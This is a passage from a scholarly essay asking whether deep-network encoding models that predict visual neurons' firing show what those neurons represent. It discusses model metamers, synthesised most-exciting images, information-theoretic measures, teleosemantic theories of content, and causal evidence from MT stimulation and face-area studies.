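Several modellers published replies to Bowers and colleagues. Golan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, agree that a good model should account for designed experiments as well as natural images. They argue that networks are well suited to this because they produce a prediction for any image, and that research makes progress by finding where particular networks fail. Jang and colleagues' study fits this description, since training networks on noisy images brought them closer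 to human behaviour and fMRI responses. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, object that the critics offer no better model, and propose adding more kinds of comparison to Brain-Score.

These replies defend building networks well, but they don't justify inferring what a neuron encodes from a high score on photographs. Bowers and colleagues are right about that, as the face-label example shows. Their preference for psychological experiments doesn't follow as easily, because designed stimuli can test neurons as well as behaviour. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* recommends fitting models to large collections of natural images, then using artificial stimuli, designed around a specific phenomenon or a part of the model, to find out what the fitted models miss. Wang and colleagues' test takes this form.

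### Different images, identical activations

Researchers usually design a stimulus around a guess about which property matters. They can avoid guessing by using the network to find test images called model metamers. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Model metamers are different images that produce nearly the same activations in a network.

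Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph and store the activations of one layer.
2. Start a second image as white noise.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the second image should change to bring its activations closer to the stored ones, and adjust all the pixels slightly.
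4. Repeat until the activations match, leaving the network's weights alone throughout.
5. Keep the result only if the match is far better than for random pairs of images, and the network gives both images the same label.

In a network that passes signals only forwards, two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, though they can differ at earlier ones. If the network ignores what people ignore, people should still recognise a dog in a metamer of a dog photograph, even if it looks odd.

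People sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They easily recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell steadily with depth and was close to chance for the last layers, whose metamers often looked like noise. The first five networks tested included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of neural prediction. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose metamers sounded like noise.

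If two images produce the same features, so that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′), then an encoding model predicts the same response to both, because *w* · φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*′) for any weights *w*. A model built on a late layer must therefore predict that every neuron responds alike to the dog and to its noise-like metamer. But some neurons must respond differently, since people see a dog in only one of the images. Feather and colleagues tested people, not neurons, so their result doesn't establish which brain areas distinguish the two images, though IT is an obvious candidate.

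Neural predictivity was a poor guide to the problem. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues compared how well people recognised a layer's metamers with how well the same layer predicted responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Tests on natural photographs therefore fail to reveal large differences in what networks are insensitive to. This may be another reason such different networks get similar scores.

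The networks differed from one another as well as from people. Other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard network, and the metamers they could recognise tended to be the ones that people recognised. Training a network to resist adversarial changes to its images made its metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task.

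According to Feather and colleagues, failing the test rules out the network as a full account of human recognition, but the brain might still contain the network's features along with others. Passing would mean little on its own, because a model that copied its input would also pass.

### Synthesising an image for one neuron

Researchers can apply the same mathematics to a single neuron. They change an image's pixels to raise the response that an encoding model predicts for that neuron, rather than to match stored activations. The result is called a most exciting image, and showing it to the animal tests the model where its prediction is most extreme.

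Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) called this procedure an "inception loop" in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They applied it to V1 in five awake mice:

1. Record more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse while it views 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 photographs ten times each.
2. Overnight, train a data-driven convolutional network on the recordings.
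3. Choose 150 neurons per mouse that respond reliably and that the model predicts reasonably well.
4. For each neuron, start from a random image *x* and compute the gradient of the predicted response *f*(*x*), which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel.
5. Move the image a small step in that direction, *x* ← *x* + η∇*f*(*x*), where η sets the size of the step. Repeat until the image settles, with added constraints that keep it well behaved.
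6. Adjust all the finished images to the same brightness and contrast. Over the following days, show them to the same neurons along with control images.

Step 6 matters because higher contrast alone can raise a response. Suppose a cell's response depends on only two pixels and equals 3*x*₁ − *x*₂. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, so without a limit the image's contrast would keep increasing. If the contrast is fixed so that *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1, the best image is about (0.95, −0.32), and the response is about 3.16. This image has the same pattern as the cell's weights, so for a linear cell the most exciting image is the receptive field, and we would learn nothing new from the procedure.

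Many of the mouse neurons' most exciting images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, unlike the striped Gabor patches that standard models of V1 predict. Walker and colleagues compared each image with the neuron's linear receptive field, the best possible Gabor patch according to the model, and the best of 5,000 new photographs. They showed the photographs both in full and cropped to the size and position of the synthesised image.

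| Control image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, full size | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the most informative, because a model built from Gabor filters and energy terms implies that a Gabor patch is the best possible stimulus, and for most of these neurons it wasn't. The best cropped photographs looked very similar to the synthesised images, so the patterns aren't merely artefacts of the optimisation. Such photographs are rare, however. The model predicts that only 1.6% of the photographs would drive a neuron even half as strongly as its synthesised image.

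Unlike a list of fitted weights, a most exciting image also stays the same when the model's features are rewritten in another basis.

### How far synthesised images can control firing

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did a similar experiment in macaque area V4, using features from a network trained to recognise objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes the natural images as 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Bashivan and colleagues tried to "stretch" a recording site, driving it beyond its usual maximum. They also tried to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, which is harder because their receptive fields often overlap.

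According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons responded about 40% more strongly to the stretching images than to natural ones. The researchers could also raise the activity of most of the neurons they tested with little increase in the activity of neighbouring neurons. Bashivan and colleagues describe this control as not yet perfect.

This test is more demanding than predicting responses to held-out photographs. If the model had relied on a confound, optimisation would have exaggerated the wrong property. In the earlier example, maximising the face label could produce a face with few strong curves, and the cell would barely respond.

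Yet researchers can use a model to control neurons even when it predicts their responses fairly poorly. MIT News reports that the models were about 54% accurate in predicting responses to the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. Suppose the best photograph drives a cell to 50 spikes per second, and the model predicts 80, 90 and 100 for three synthetic images. If the real responses are 75, 65 and 70, all three exceed the response to the photograph, even though the model ranked them wrongly. To drive a neuron beyond its response to photographs, the model only has to be roughly right about which images produce high responses. The 40% increase is therefore compatible with the fall in accuracy, and the fall is the better guide to how far the model can be trusted on unfamiliar images.

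DiCarlo told MIT News that critics had questioned whether such models provide understanding, and answered, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, fault Bowers and colleagues for overlooking this experiment and Sexton and Love's, which they think go beyond the usual comparisons. But they conclude that the experiments have so far improved prediction and control, and have not established which causal mechanism produces the responses. That seems right. The researchers changed the neurons' activity only by changing the image, so the experiment tests only the path from stimulus to response.

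Experimenters can also search for images that strongly activate a neuron without using an encoding model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network reveals coding principles and neuronal preferences*. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, and showed a monkey a batch of generated images while recording a neuron in IT. A genetic algorithm then kept and recombined the lists that had produced the strongest firing, and they repeated the cycle with the new lists. Some of the resulting images resembled animals or familiar people, and others fitted no obvious category.

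The neuron's own firing guides the search, so errors in an encoding model can't misdirect it, but the search can find only images that the generator can produce. The generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* learned to reconstruct images from the activations of a recognition network, and can produce a vast range of contours, colours and textures that don't belong to any particular object. A generator that produces only realistic objects would return an object for any cell, including one that responds only to curvature. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* addresses this problem by running two searches in the same session for the same neurons in V1, V4 and posterior IT, each with a different generator, and mixing their images.

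In humans, researchers have used image synthesis mainly to test claims about whole brain regions. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, built encoding models for regions thought to respond selectively to faces, places and bodies. They used the models to look for counterexamples by screening large numbers of photographs and synthesising new images. Every image with a very high predicted response clearly belonged to the expected category, so the claim of selectivity survived a serious attempt to refute it. But the search depended on the model, so it could have missed a non-face that drives the face region for reasons the model hadn't learned.

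*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* tested such predictions in the scanner. The researchers averaged encoding models from eight people. Out of 72,000 photographs, they picked the 40 with the highest predicted response in a region and compared them with 40 predicted to give an average response. They also synthesised images for the same purpose. The activity they recorded matched the intended pattern well.

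### What the most exciting image leaves open

A most exciting image is good evidence about selectivity, in the sense of which pattern drives a cell hardest. But it is one point on the cell's tuning curve, and cells that share that point can differ everywhere else. Here are three hypothetical cells, with responses in spikes per second:

| | Vertical stripes | Same stripes, shifted half a cycle | Horizontal stripes | Blank screen |
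|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cell B | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Cell C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The procedure could return the same vertical stripes for all three. It would not show that B and C respond the same way wherever exactly the stripes are, as complex cells do, or that horizontal stripes suppress C.

Walker and colleagues looked for signs of such indifference. They ran the optimisation from different random starting images, got similar results each time, and took this to mean that the selected cells had few obvious invariances. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Starting from a neuron's most exciting image, they searched for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each kept at least 85% of the maximum predicted response.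 As expected, simulated simple cells gave nearly identical images, and simulated complex cells gave the same stripes in different positions.

Real V1 neurons in mice covered the whole range between these two. In many, one part of the receptive field required a fixed, coarse pattern, while the other accepted almost any patch cut from a particular fine texture. Nobody had described this pattern before, and Ding and colleagues call it bipartite invariance. They tested especially varied images on 500 neurons in eight mice. On average, these images drove their target neurons to 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. Images that differed just as much from the most exciting one, but in random directions, drove the neurons much less. These neurons therefore tolerate variation in specific directions, and the stability that Walker and colleagues observed was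 weak evidence that V1 neurons lack invariances.

The low end of the tuning curve also has structure. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* synthesised the images that drive macaque neurons most and least, and screened 1.2 million photographs for natural examples of both. In V1 and V4, a neuron's least activating images tended to resemble one another, just as its most activating images did. Low firing in such a neuron can therefore signal that a particular pattern is present, as well as that the preferred one is absent. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* had earlier synthesised images for several chosen firing rates, so it also sampled the middle of the curve.

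The best stimulus for a nonlinear neuron isn't a good summary of how the neuron responds to other images. Walker and colleagues used each most exciting image as a linear filter to predict responses to photographs, and it predicted them less well than the ordinary linear receptive field did, even though it drove the neuron more strongly.

Synthesised images don't by themselves show what a neuron encodes, though researchers often treat them as if they do. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, for instance, calls them "visualizations of the informational content" at a recording site. Ding and colleagues noticed that in the photographs that drive bipartite cells most, the division between the two parts of the receptive field tends to fall along the boundary of an object. They suggest that the cells help to separate objects from their backgrounds. But the same change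 of texture painted on a flat wall might drive such a cell equally well. If it did, we could say that the cell responds to a change of texture, and that in natural scenes it also carries information about where objects end. Synthesising more images for the cell could not settle whether the mouse's brain treats the cell's spikes as a sign of an object's edge, because that depends on what other neurons do with them.

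## What must be true of a neuron, beyond predictable firing, for it to represent something?

How other neurons use a cell's spikes matters on some accounts of representation but not others. According to premise 3 of the inference, a neuron represents whatever features its responses specifically depend on, even if nothing later in the brain uses its spikes. People who reject the premise think representation requires something more, but they disagree about what.

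### Carried, usable or used

Baker and colleagues divide accounts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, provided the dependence isn't spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and each layer of an artificial network represents the network's input. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could read. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

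The same cells can represent something at one level but not at another. Signals leaving the retina contain information about whether a cat is in view, so the retina represents cats at Level 1. A weighted sum can extract this information from IT responses but not from retinal signals. If a usable format means one that a weighted sum can read, then IT represents cats at Level 2 and the retina does not. But this depends on the choice of reader, since the rest of the visual system does find cats in retinal signals. IT represents cats at Level 3 only if some later process uses the information.

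An encoding model reaches only Level 1, because it shows that responses depend on the image in a certain way but includes nothing that reads those responses. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. That is reasonable as long as researchers draw conclusions at the same level as their evidence, but Baker and colleagues observe that neuroscientists who find a correlation often talk as though later areas use the information. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they think at and which they publish at. Some reported thinking at a higher level than they published at, and none reported the reverse.

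### What researchers are willing to call a representation

Favela and Machery ran a larger survey in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). Of the 736 people who completed it, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read about imaginary experiments on the fusiform face area (FFA), a region of the human temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the FFA's activity "represents" the stimulus, and whether each of five other descriptions applied, including "responds to" and "carries information about".

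A large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. Yet when judging a particular case, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the neural activity represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so the average wasn't the result of a split between two opposed camps. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus or carried information about it.

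Favela and Machery also varied the story. It made little difference whether the recording came from one neuron or the whole region. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the region responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the survey found no clear effect among neuroscientists. Describing the region as part of a wider face-processing network had no detectable effect on the use of "represents". When the region responded once to a house, both groups were unwilling to say it had misrepresented the house.

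Favela and Machery conclude from their survey that the concept of representation is unclear and doesn't separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire. In a discussion of their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they accept that participants may simply have wanted to know more before saying that a brain had made a mistake. Richmond (2023) argues that the survey's design doesn't suit its purpose and that its conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, agrees that no accepted definition exists but says this hasn't held back research.

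The result about function is the most relevant to premise 3, and also the easiest to read too much into. Telling people that a region belongs to a network gives them much weaker evidence of use than telling them that stimulating or damaging it changes what a person sees. So the survey doesn't show that neuroscientists would ignore evidence of use.

### Measuring what a response carries

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues think researchers agree more than their vocabulary suggests. They distinguish four kinds of evidence that researchers cite for representation: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They define the first three using information theory.

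The entropy of a variable, *H*, measures how uncertain its value is. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with four has 2 bits, and one with eight has 3 bits. The mutual information between a feature *s* and a response *r* is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*s*;*r*) = *H*(*s*) − *H*(*s*|*r*) = *H*(*r*) − *H*(*r*|*s*)

where *H*(*s*|*r*) is the uncertainty about *s* that remains once *r* is known. Dividing the mutual information by one entropy or the other gives two different measures:

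sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*)

Two hypothetical cells show that predicting a cell's response from the stimulus differs from decoding the stimulus from the response. Cell A's stimulus is a bar at one of eight equally likely orientations. The cell fires for four of them and stays silent for the other four. Cell B has four equally likely response levels. It gives one of the top two when a bar is present and one of the bottom two when there is none.

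| | Feature | *H*(*s*) | *H*(*r*) | *I*(*s*;*r*) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | Orientation of the bar | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |
| Cell B | Presence of a bar | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |

An encoding model given the orientation predicts cell A's response perfectly, but that response narrows the orientation down only to four possibilities. A decoder can always determine from cell B's response whether a bar is present, but an encoding model given only that information can't predict which of two levels the response will take.

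Encoding models therefore mainly estimate specificity. Since *I*(*s*;*r*) = *H*(*r*) − *H*(*r*|*s*), specificity equals 1 − *H*(*r*|*s*)/*H*(*r*), the share of the response's variability that disappears once the feature is known. The usual score for an encoding model, the share of variance explained, has the same form:

1 − var(*r* − *m*(*s*))/var(*r*)

where *m*(*s*) is the model's prediction. Variance replaces entropy because researchers can estimate it from less data. The match is imperfect. A fitted model may miss part of the dependence, in which case the estimate is too low. Noise also lowers specificity, while dividing a score by the noise ceiling removes its effect. If half of a cell's variance is noise and a model captures the other half completely, the model explains 50% of all the variance and 100% of the explainable variance.

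The feature *s* can also be a list of features, such as the activations in a network layer. Suppose 1,024 equally likely images all differ in their activations, so that *H*(*s*) is 10 bits, and a noise-free cell has four equally likely response levels. Its specificity to the full list is 2/2 = 1, and its sensitivity is 2/10 = 0.2. A perfect encoding score would show that the layer's features jointly account for the firing, although the firing reveals little about most of them. Pohl and colleagues likewise note that cells that respond to several features are specific only to the combination.

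### Ignoring everything else

Invariance concerns the features that ought not to matter. For another feature *n*,

invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*)/*H*(*r*|*s*)

The numerator is the information that the response still carries about *n* once *s* is fixed. In cell B, fixing whether a bar is present leaves two possible response levels, or 1 bit. The cell's invariance to contrast is 1 − 1/1 = 0 if image contrast determines which level occurs, and 1 − 0/1 = 1 if noise does. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

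Pohl and colleagues also calculate sensitivity with another feature held fixed, as *I*(*s*;*r*|*n*)/*H*(*s*|*n*). The cell that responds only to curvature would have a sensitivity of 0 to faces when curvature is held fixed.

Sometimes the right feature is a relation. Suppose two neighbouring patches of an image are each bright or dark, independently and with equal probability, and a cell fires only when they differ. Its sensitivity to either patch alone is 0, because knowing that it fired leaves each patch as likely to be bright as dark. Its sensitivity to whether they differ is 1. Pohl and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this case and conclude that the cell represents the relation.

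Any noise-free cell has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 if we let *s* be the output of the rule that turns images into its firing rate, such as 3*f*₁ + *f*₂. With *s* fixed, no other feature makes any difference to its firing. A sufficiently good encoding model already provides this rule, so these measures can't justify the step from "the cell fires according to this rule" to "the cell represents an edge" or "a face".

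Sensitivity alone would also wrongly suggest that the retina represents object category at least as well as IT does. Processing can't add information about the image, so IT can't be more sensitive to category than the retinal signals it depends on. But IT responses are more specific to category and less affected by an object's position or angle.

Functionality, the remaining item on the list, has no comparable formula. It requires that the brain use the response as a source of information about the feature, and whether the brain does so is a causal question.

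### Why information leaves content open

The classic V1 cell responds to an edge in the image, which may be the boundary of an object or part of a texture. If controlled images show that the cell fires just as strongly for a line painted on a wall as for the wall's corner, its firing follows the edge in the image more closely than the boundary in the world. But if we conclude that a cell represents whatever its firing follows most closely, we will always choose whatever lies nearest to the cell's input.

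*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) discusses animals that flee from a dark shape expanding in their view. The neural activity behind the escape follows the expanding pattern of light. Light isn't dangerous, though, and researchers generally assume that the animal represents something worth fleeing from. Judged by the information it carries, the activity would represent an expanding dark patch, but explaining the escape seems to require that it represent danger.

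Information-only views also imply that neural activity can never misrepresent anything. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do, that the outlet produces the same activity in the FFA as a real face. At Level 1, the activity then represents "a face or a face-like outlet", so it represents the outlet correctly. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by widening the content to include whatever caused the response.

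Neural responses can carry as much information about a scene when a person makes a mistake about it as when they don't. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift or flip the image entering the eyes, reaches to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual responses depend on the scene as reliably as before. To explain the failed reach, we need to know how the brain uses those responses to guide the hand.

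Pohl and colleagues allow that a representation can be inaccurate, and give the example of a novice who mistakes other trees for beeches. Such mistakes lower the representation's sensitivity to tree species. But a state that accurately signals some broader class of trees could also have low sensitivity to species, so treating low sensitivity as a sign of error assumes we already know what the state is supposed to indicate.

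### How function could fix content

Many philosophers think that what a representation is about depends at least partly on biological functions, such as the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes these views, which are called teleological theories.

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with things whose functions come from people. As Feser (2010) recounts, a doorbell's ringing means that someone is pressing the button even when a fault causes the ringing, because the bell's function is to indicate when the button is pressed. Dretske thought that biological needs could supply functions without a designer. One of his examples was a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide it down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from surface water whose oxygen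 is toxic to it. A bar magnet held nearby can send the bacterium the wrong way. If the function of its internal magnets is to indicate the safe direction, they have then misrepresented that direction.

Dretske also explained how learning could create a function. In Stich's summary, a state *C* in the brain at first only indicates a condition *F*. Conditioning then makes *C* a cause of a movement *M*, and does so because *C* indicates *F*. From then on, *C* has the function of indicating *F*, so it represents *F*. On this account, *C* does not represent other things that correlate with it if they played no part in establishing the link between *C* and *M*, and *C* can occur in error when *F* is absent.

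Ruth Millikan put more weight on the consumer of a signal. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a producer and a consumer that evolved together, each depending on the other to do its job. They can be two animals or two mechanisms inside one animal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the idea to monkeys' alarm calls. A call's content is the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. If they respond with the manoeuvre that protects them from eagles, the call means that an eagle is near, even when the caller has seen only a pigeon.

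The two theories can disagree about what a state represents when false alarms do much less harm than missed threats. Suppose an animal's alarm state occurs 100 times, for 10 hawks and 90 harmless birds. Fleeing uses one unit of energy, and failing to flee from a hawk does as much harm as losing 100 units. Fleeing every time therefore loses 100 units and never fleeing loses the equivalent of 1,000, so natural selection could easily preserve the alarm. But only 10% of the alarms are for hawks, so the alarm is a poor indicator of them. The state can still represent hawks if representation depends on the benefit to the consumer, but this is harder to defend if representation requires reliable indication. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to build representation out of correlation and function fails, though he thinks it points towards a better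 theory.

Nicholas Shea's more recent account still relies on correlation. Roughly, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the organism succeeds at a task. Something can count as a task because of evolution, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. If fleeing from expanding dark shapes works because some of them are predators, then predators are part of the explanation.

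Under all three approaches, what the V1 cell represents depends partly on what happens after it fires. If a later area uses its spikes to separate objects from their backgrounds, and this helps the animal because object boundaries often cause the spikes, the cell represents a boundary. When a line painted on a wall makes it fire, it misrepresents the line as a boundary. If another area uses the same spikes to judge what a surface is made of, the cell represents an element of texture for that area. Two cells with identical encoding models could therefore represent different things, and one cell could represent different things for different areas.

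Establishing the function is difficult. Baker, Lansdell and Kording list several proposals for V1: that it encodes natural scenes sparsely, perhaps to save energy, that it prepares for object recognition, or that it helps determine how certain the animal should be. They also describe a disagreement about what makes something a function. On backward-looking views, a part's function is whatever past selection favoured it for doing, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise. On forward-looking views, its function is what it contributes to the system's present goals. Forward-looking views can easily explain how a visual area that has learned to respond to written words has that function, but backward-looking views must appeal to some process of selection within the reader's lifetime.

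Even when philosophers agree on what a cell is for, what it represents may be unclear. Frogs snap at worms, and also at cardboard cutouts that move like worms. Philosophers agree that the responsible cells help the frog eat, but still dispute whether they represent "frog food" or "small moving object". It is similarly unclear whether the bacterium represents "this way to safe water" or "this way to magnetic north". Function-based theories explain how a state could be wrong and exclude many irrelevant correlations, but they don't guarantee one correct description of what the state represents.

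Baker, Lansdell and Kording combine the main demands into four criteria. The activity must correspond to the feature, help to cause behaviour, play a causal role that no other activity duplicates, and have a purpose that distinguishes success from error. The third is the most doubtful. Brains may well carry duplicates, and a duplicated representation still represents, just as a map is still a map when there is a second copy. Baker and colleagues soften the criterion by allowing that duplicated activity may all belong to one representation.

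### Does the argument against decoding apply to encoding?

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against a related inference, which they call the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. The dictum's best defence relies on linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the responses. A single neuron could do something similar, so if a linear classifier can decode the information, the brain presumably can too.

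Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from fMRI recordings of V1, even though a typical voxel is too large to resolve the columns of cells that share a preferred orientation. The classifier may be using a slightly uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the outer edge of the pattern. V1 undoubtedly carries information about orientation, but successful decoding doesn't show which signal the classifier used.

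Higher decoding accuracy isn't stronger evidence that a brain area represents something. One study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from the human counterpart of area MT, a region specialised for motion. Most cells in MT signal direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, so going by accuracy alone, one would pick the wrong area. A failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. In the face-responsive patches at the front of the macaque temporal lobe, researchers couldn't decode facial identity from fMRI, though recordings from single neurons showed it clearly.

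Ritchie and colleagues don't discuss whether their argument extends to encoding models, but part of it does. An encoding model can also use any regularity that improves its predictions, and accurate prediction doesn't identify the features responsible. With fMRI, the same large-scale biases can help a model predict a voxel. This particular problem doesn't arise with recordings from a single neuron, because the model has to predict the spikes that the cell sends to other cells and can't use an accidental pattern spread over many voxels.

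Decoding, though, provides an imperfect argument that downstream neurons could use the information, because the linear classifier stands in for a neuron that might read the responses. Encoding success doesn't provide even that. The weighted sum in an encoding model runs from the model's features to the recorded cell, so it describes how signals might reach the cell but not how other neurons might use its response.

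Linking the responses to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues think simply predicting behaviour is still not enough, since an area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer studies that use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. In some object recognition experiments, for example, people responded faster when the activity pattern lay further from the boundary between two categories. This is better evidence about format than accuracy alone, though it is still observational.

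### Motion in area MT

The best-known case that the brain uses neurons' responses comes from area MT in macaques. In the usual task, a monkey watches dots, some moving together and others at random, and reports the overall direction, often with an eye movement. Pohl and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that MT's responses contribute to the report.

The first evidence came from recordings published in 1971, which showed that MT cells respond more strongly to some directions of motion than to others, so an observer can infer the direction from their firing. An encoding model could describe this tuning very well, but the tuning doesn't show whether the monkey uses a cell's signals to make its decision.

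Researchers then asked whether the firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose a cell prefers upward motion, and the monkey sees equally ambiguous dots on six trials. The cell fires 12, 10 and 9 spikes on the trials where the monkey reports "up", and 11, 8 and 7 where it reports "down". Pairing each "up" trial with each "down" trial gives nine pairs, and the "up" trial has more spikes in seven of them. The score is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. A cell unrelated to the choice would average 0.5. The dots don't favour either answer, so the firing and the choice can't be related just because both follow the stimulus.

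A 1998 experiment used a version of this test. A flat projection of a rotating transparent cylinder appears to turn first one way and then the other, although the image fits both directions equally well. Activity in MT predicted which direction the monkey reported.

A cell's activity can predict choices even if the cell doesn't influence them. Other cells might drive both its activity and the choice, or signals about the decision might feed back into visual cortex. Pohl and colleagues describe a study in which activity reflecting the choice returned from motor areas to early visual areas. Only intervening on the cell's activity can rule out these explanations.

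Salzman, Britten and Newsome made such an intervention in 1990 by passing a small current through an electrode in MT while monkeys judged the direction of the dots. Neighbouring cells in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so the current excited a group with roughly the same preference. The monkeys' reports shifted towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred.

The direction of the change in behaviour matters more than the change itself. A current that merely disrupted vision would make the monkey less accurate without biasing its answers towards the cells' preferred direction. Without stimulation, a monkey might answer "up" on 50% of ambiguous trials. If stimulating upward-preferring cells raises this to 70% and stimulating downward-preferring cells lowers it to 30%, later processing is using the activity as evidence of motion in a particular direction. The result also gives misrepresentation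 a clear meaning, since the monkey behaves as though the dots had moved in a way they didn't.

Different effects of stimulation can suggest different contents. Area LIP receives signals about motion and helps direct eye movements. Stimulating it changed how quickly monkeys reported a given direction. Pohl and colleagues take this to indicate that LIP represents the strength of the evidence for a direction.

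Chemical lesions of MT impaired monkeys' perception of motion specifically, and magnetic stimulation that suppressed the corresponding area in people had the same effect. Lesions alone would be weak evidence about what MT represents, because blinding an animal also prevents it from judging motion. But electrically stimulating MT shifts judgments toward a particular direction, and together these results make a strong case that the brain uses MT's responses as information about direction.

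The case is strongest for groups of cells, because an electrode current excites many neighbours at once and so doesn't measure what one cell contributes. It also doesn't settle whether the cells represent motion across the retina or the motion of an object in the world, since the two coincide in the simple dot task. But stimulation does show that activity in MT affects judgements of motion, which no prediction score could show, even though MT came second to V1 when researchers tried to decode motion from human fMRI.

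### Faces and objects

The evidence is more uneven for object and face features in IT and related human areas. Neuroscientists have known for decades that some IT responses signal an object's category and stay much the same as the object turns. A weighted sum of IT responses can also separate many categories. These findings establish sensitivity, some invariance and a usable format.

Some evidence links the signals to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an fMRI study in which people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode a shape's category from the object-selective area LOC when the person answered correctly, but not when they answered wrongly. In earlier visual areas, they could decode it in both cases. LOC is therefore the better candidate for the source of the answer, though lapses of attention might have weakened both the signal and the performance.

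The causal evidence is clearest for faces. Baker and colleagues report that electrical stimulation of the FFA makes people see face-like appearances, and that damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Like the evidence from MT, this supports the claim that the brain uses activity in the region as information about faces, and it is strong evidence that the activity does more than correlate with them.

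Stimulating the FFA tests a whole region and a familiar category, so it doesn't support the more detailed claims that researchers draw from encoding models. For example, it doesn't show that one cell represents a certain curve of the jaw, or the feature maps that best predict its firing. In another case from Pohl and colleagues' review, inactivating number-sensitive cells in monkeys' parietal cortex stopped the animals' behavioural responses to number, yet researchers still disagree about whether activity there represents number itself or a mixture of number and size.

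To extend the MT argument to a network's features, an experimenter would have to excite cells that share a feature and show that behaviour changes as it would if the feature were present. In MT, neighbouring cells share a preferred direction, and the monkey can report that direction with its eyes. Cells that share a preference for a weighted mixture of 20 feature maps may not be neighbours, and the monkey may be unable to report the mixture's value. It also isn't clear how the monkey's behaviour would change if its brain overestimated that value.

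## Could accurate prediction be all that talk of representation needs?

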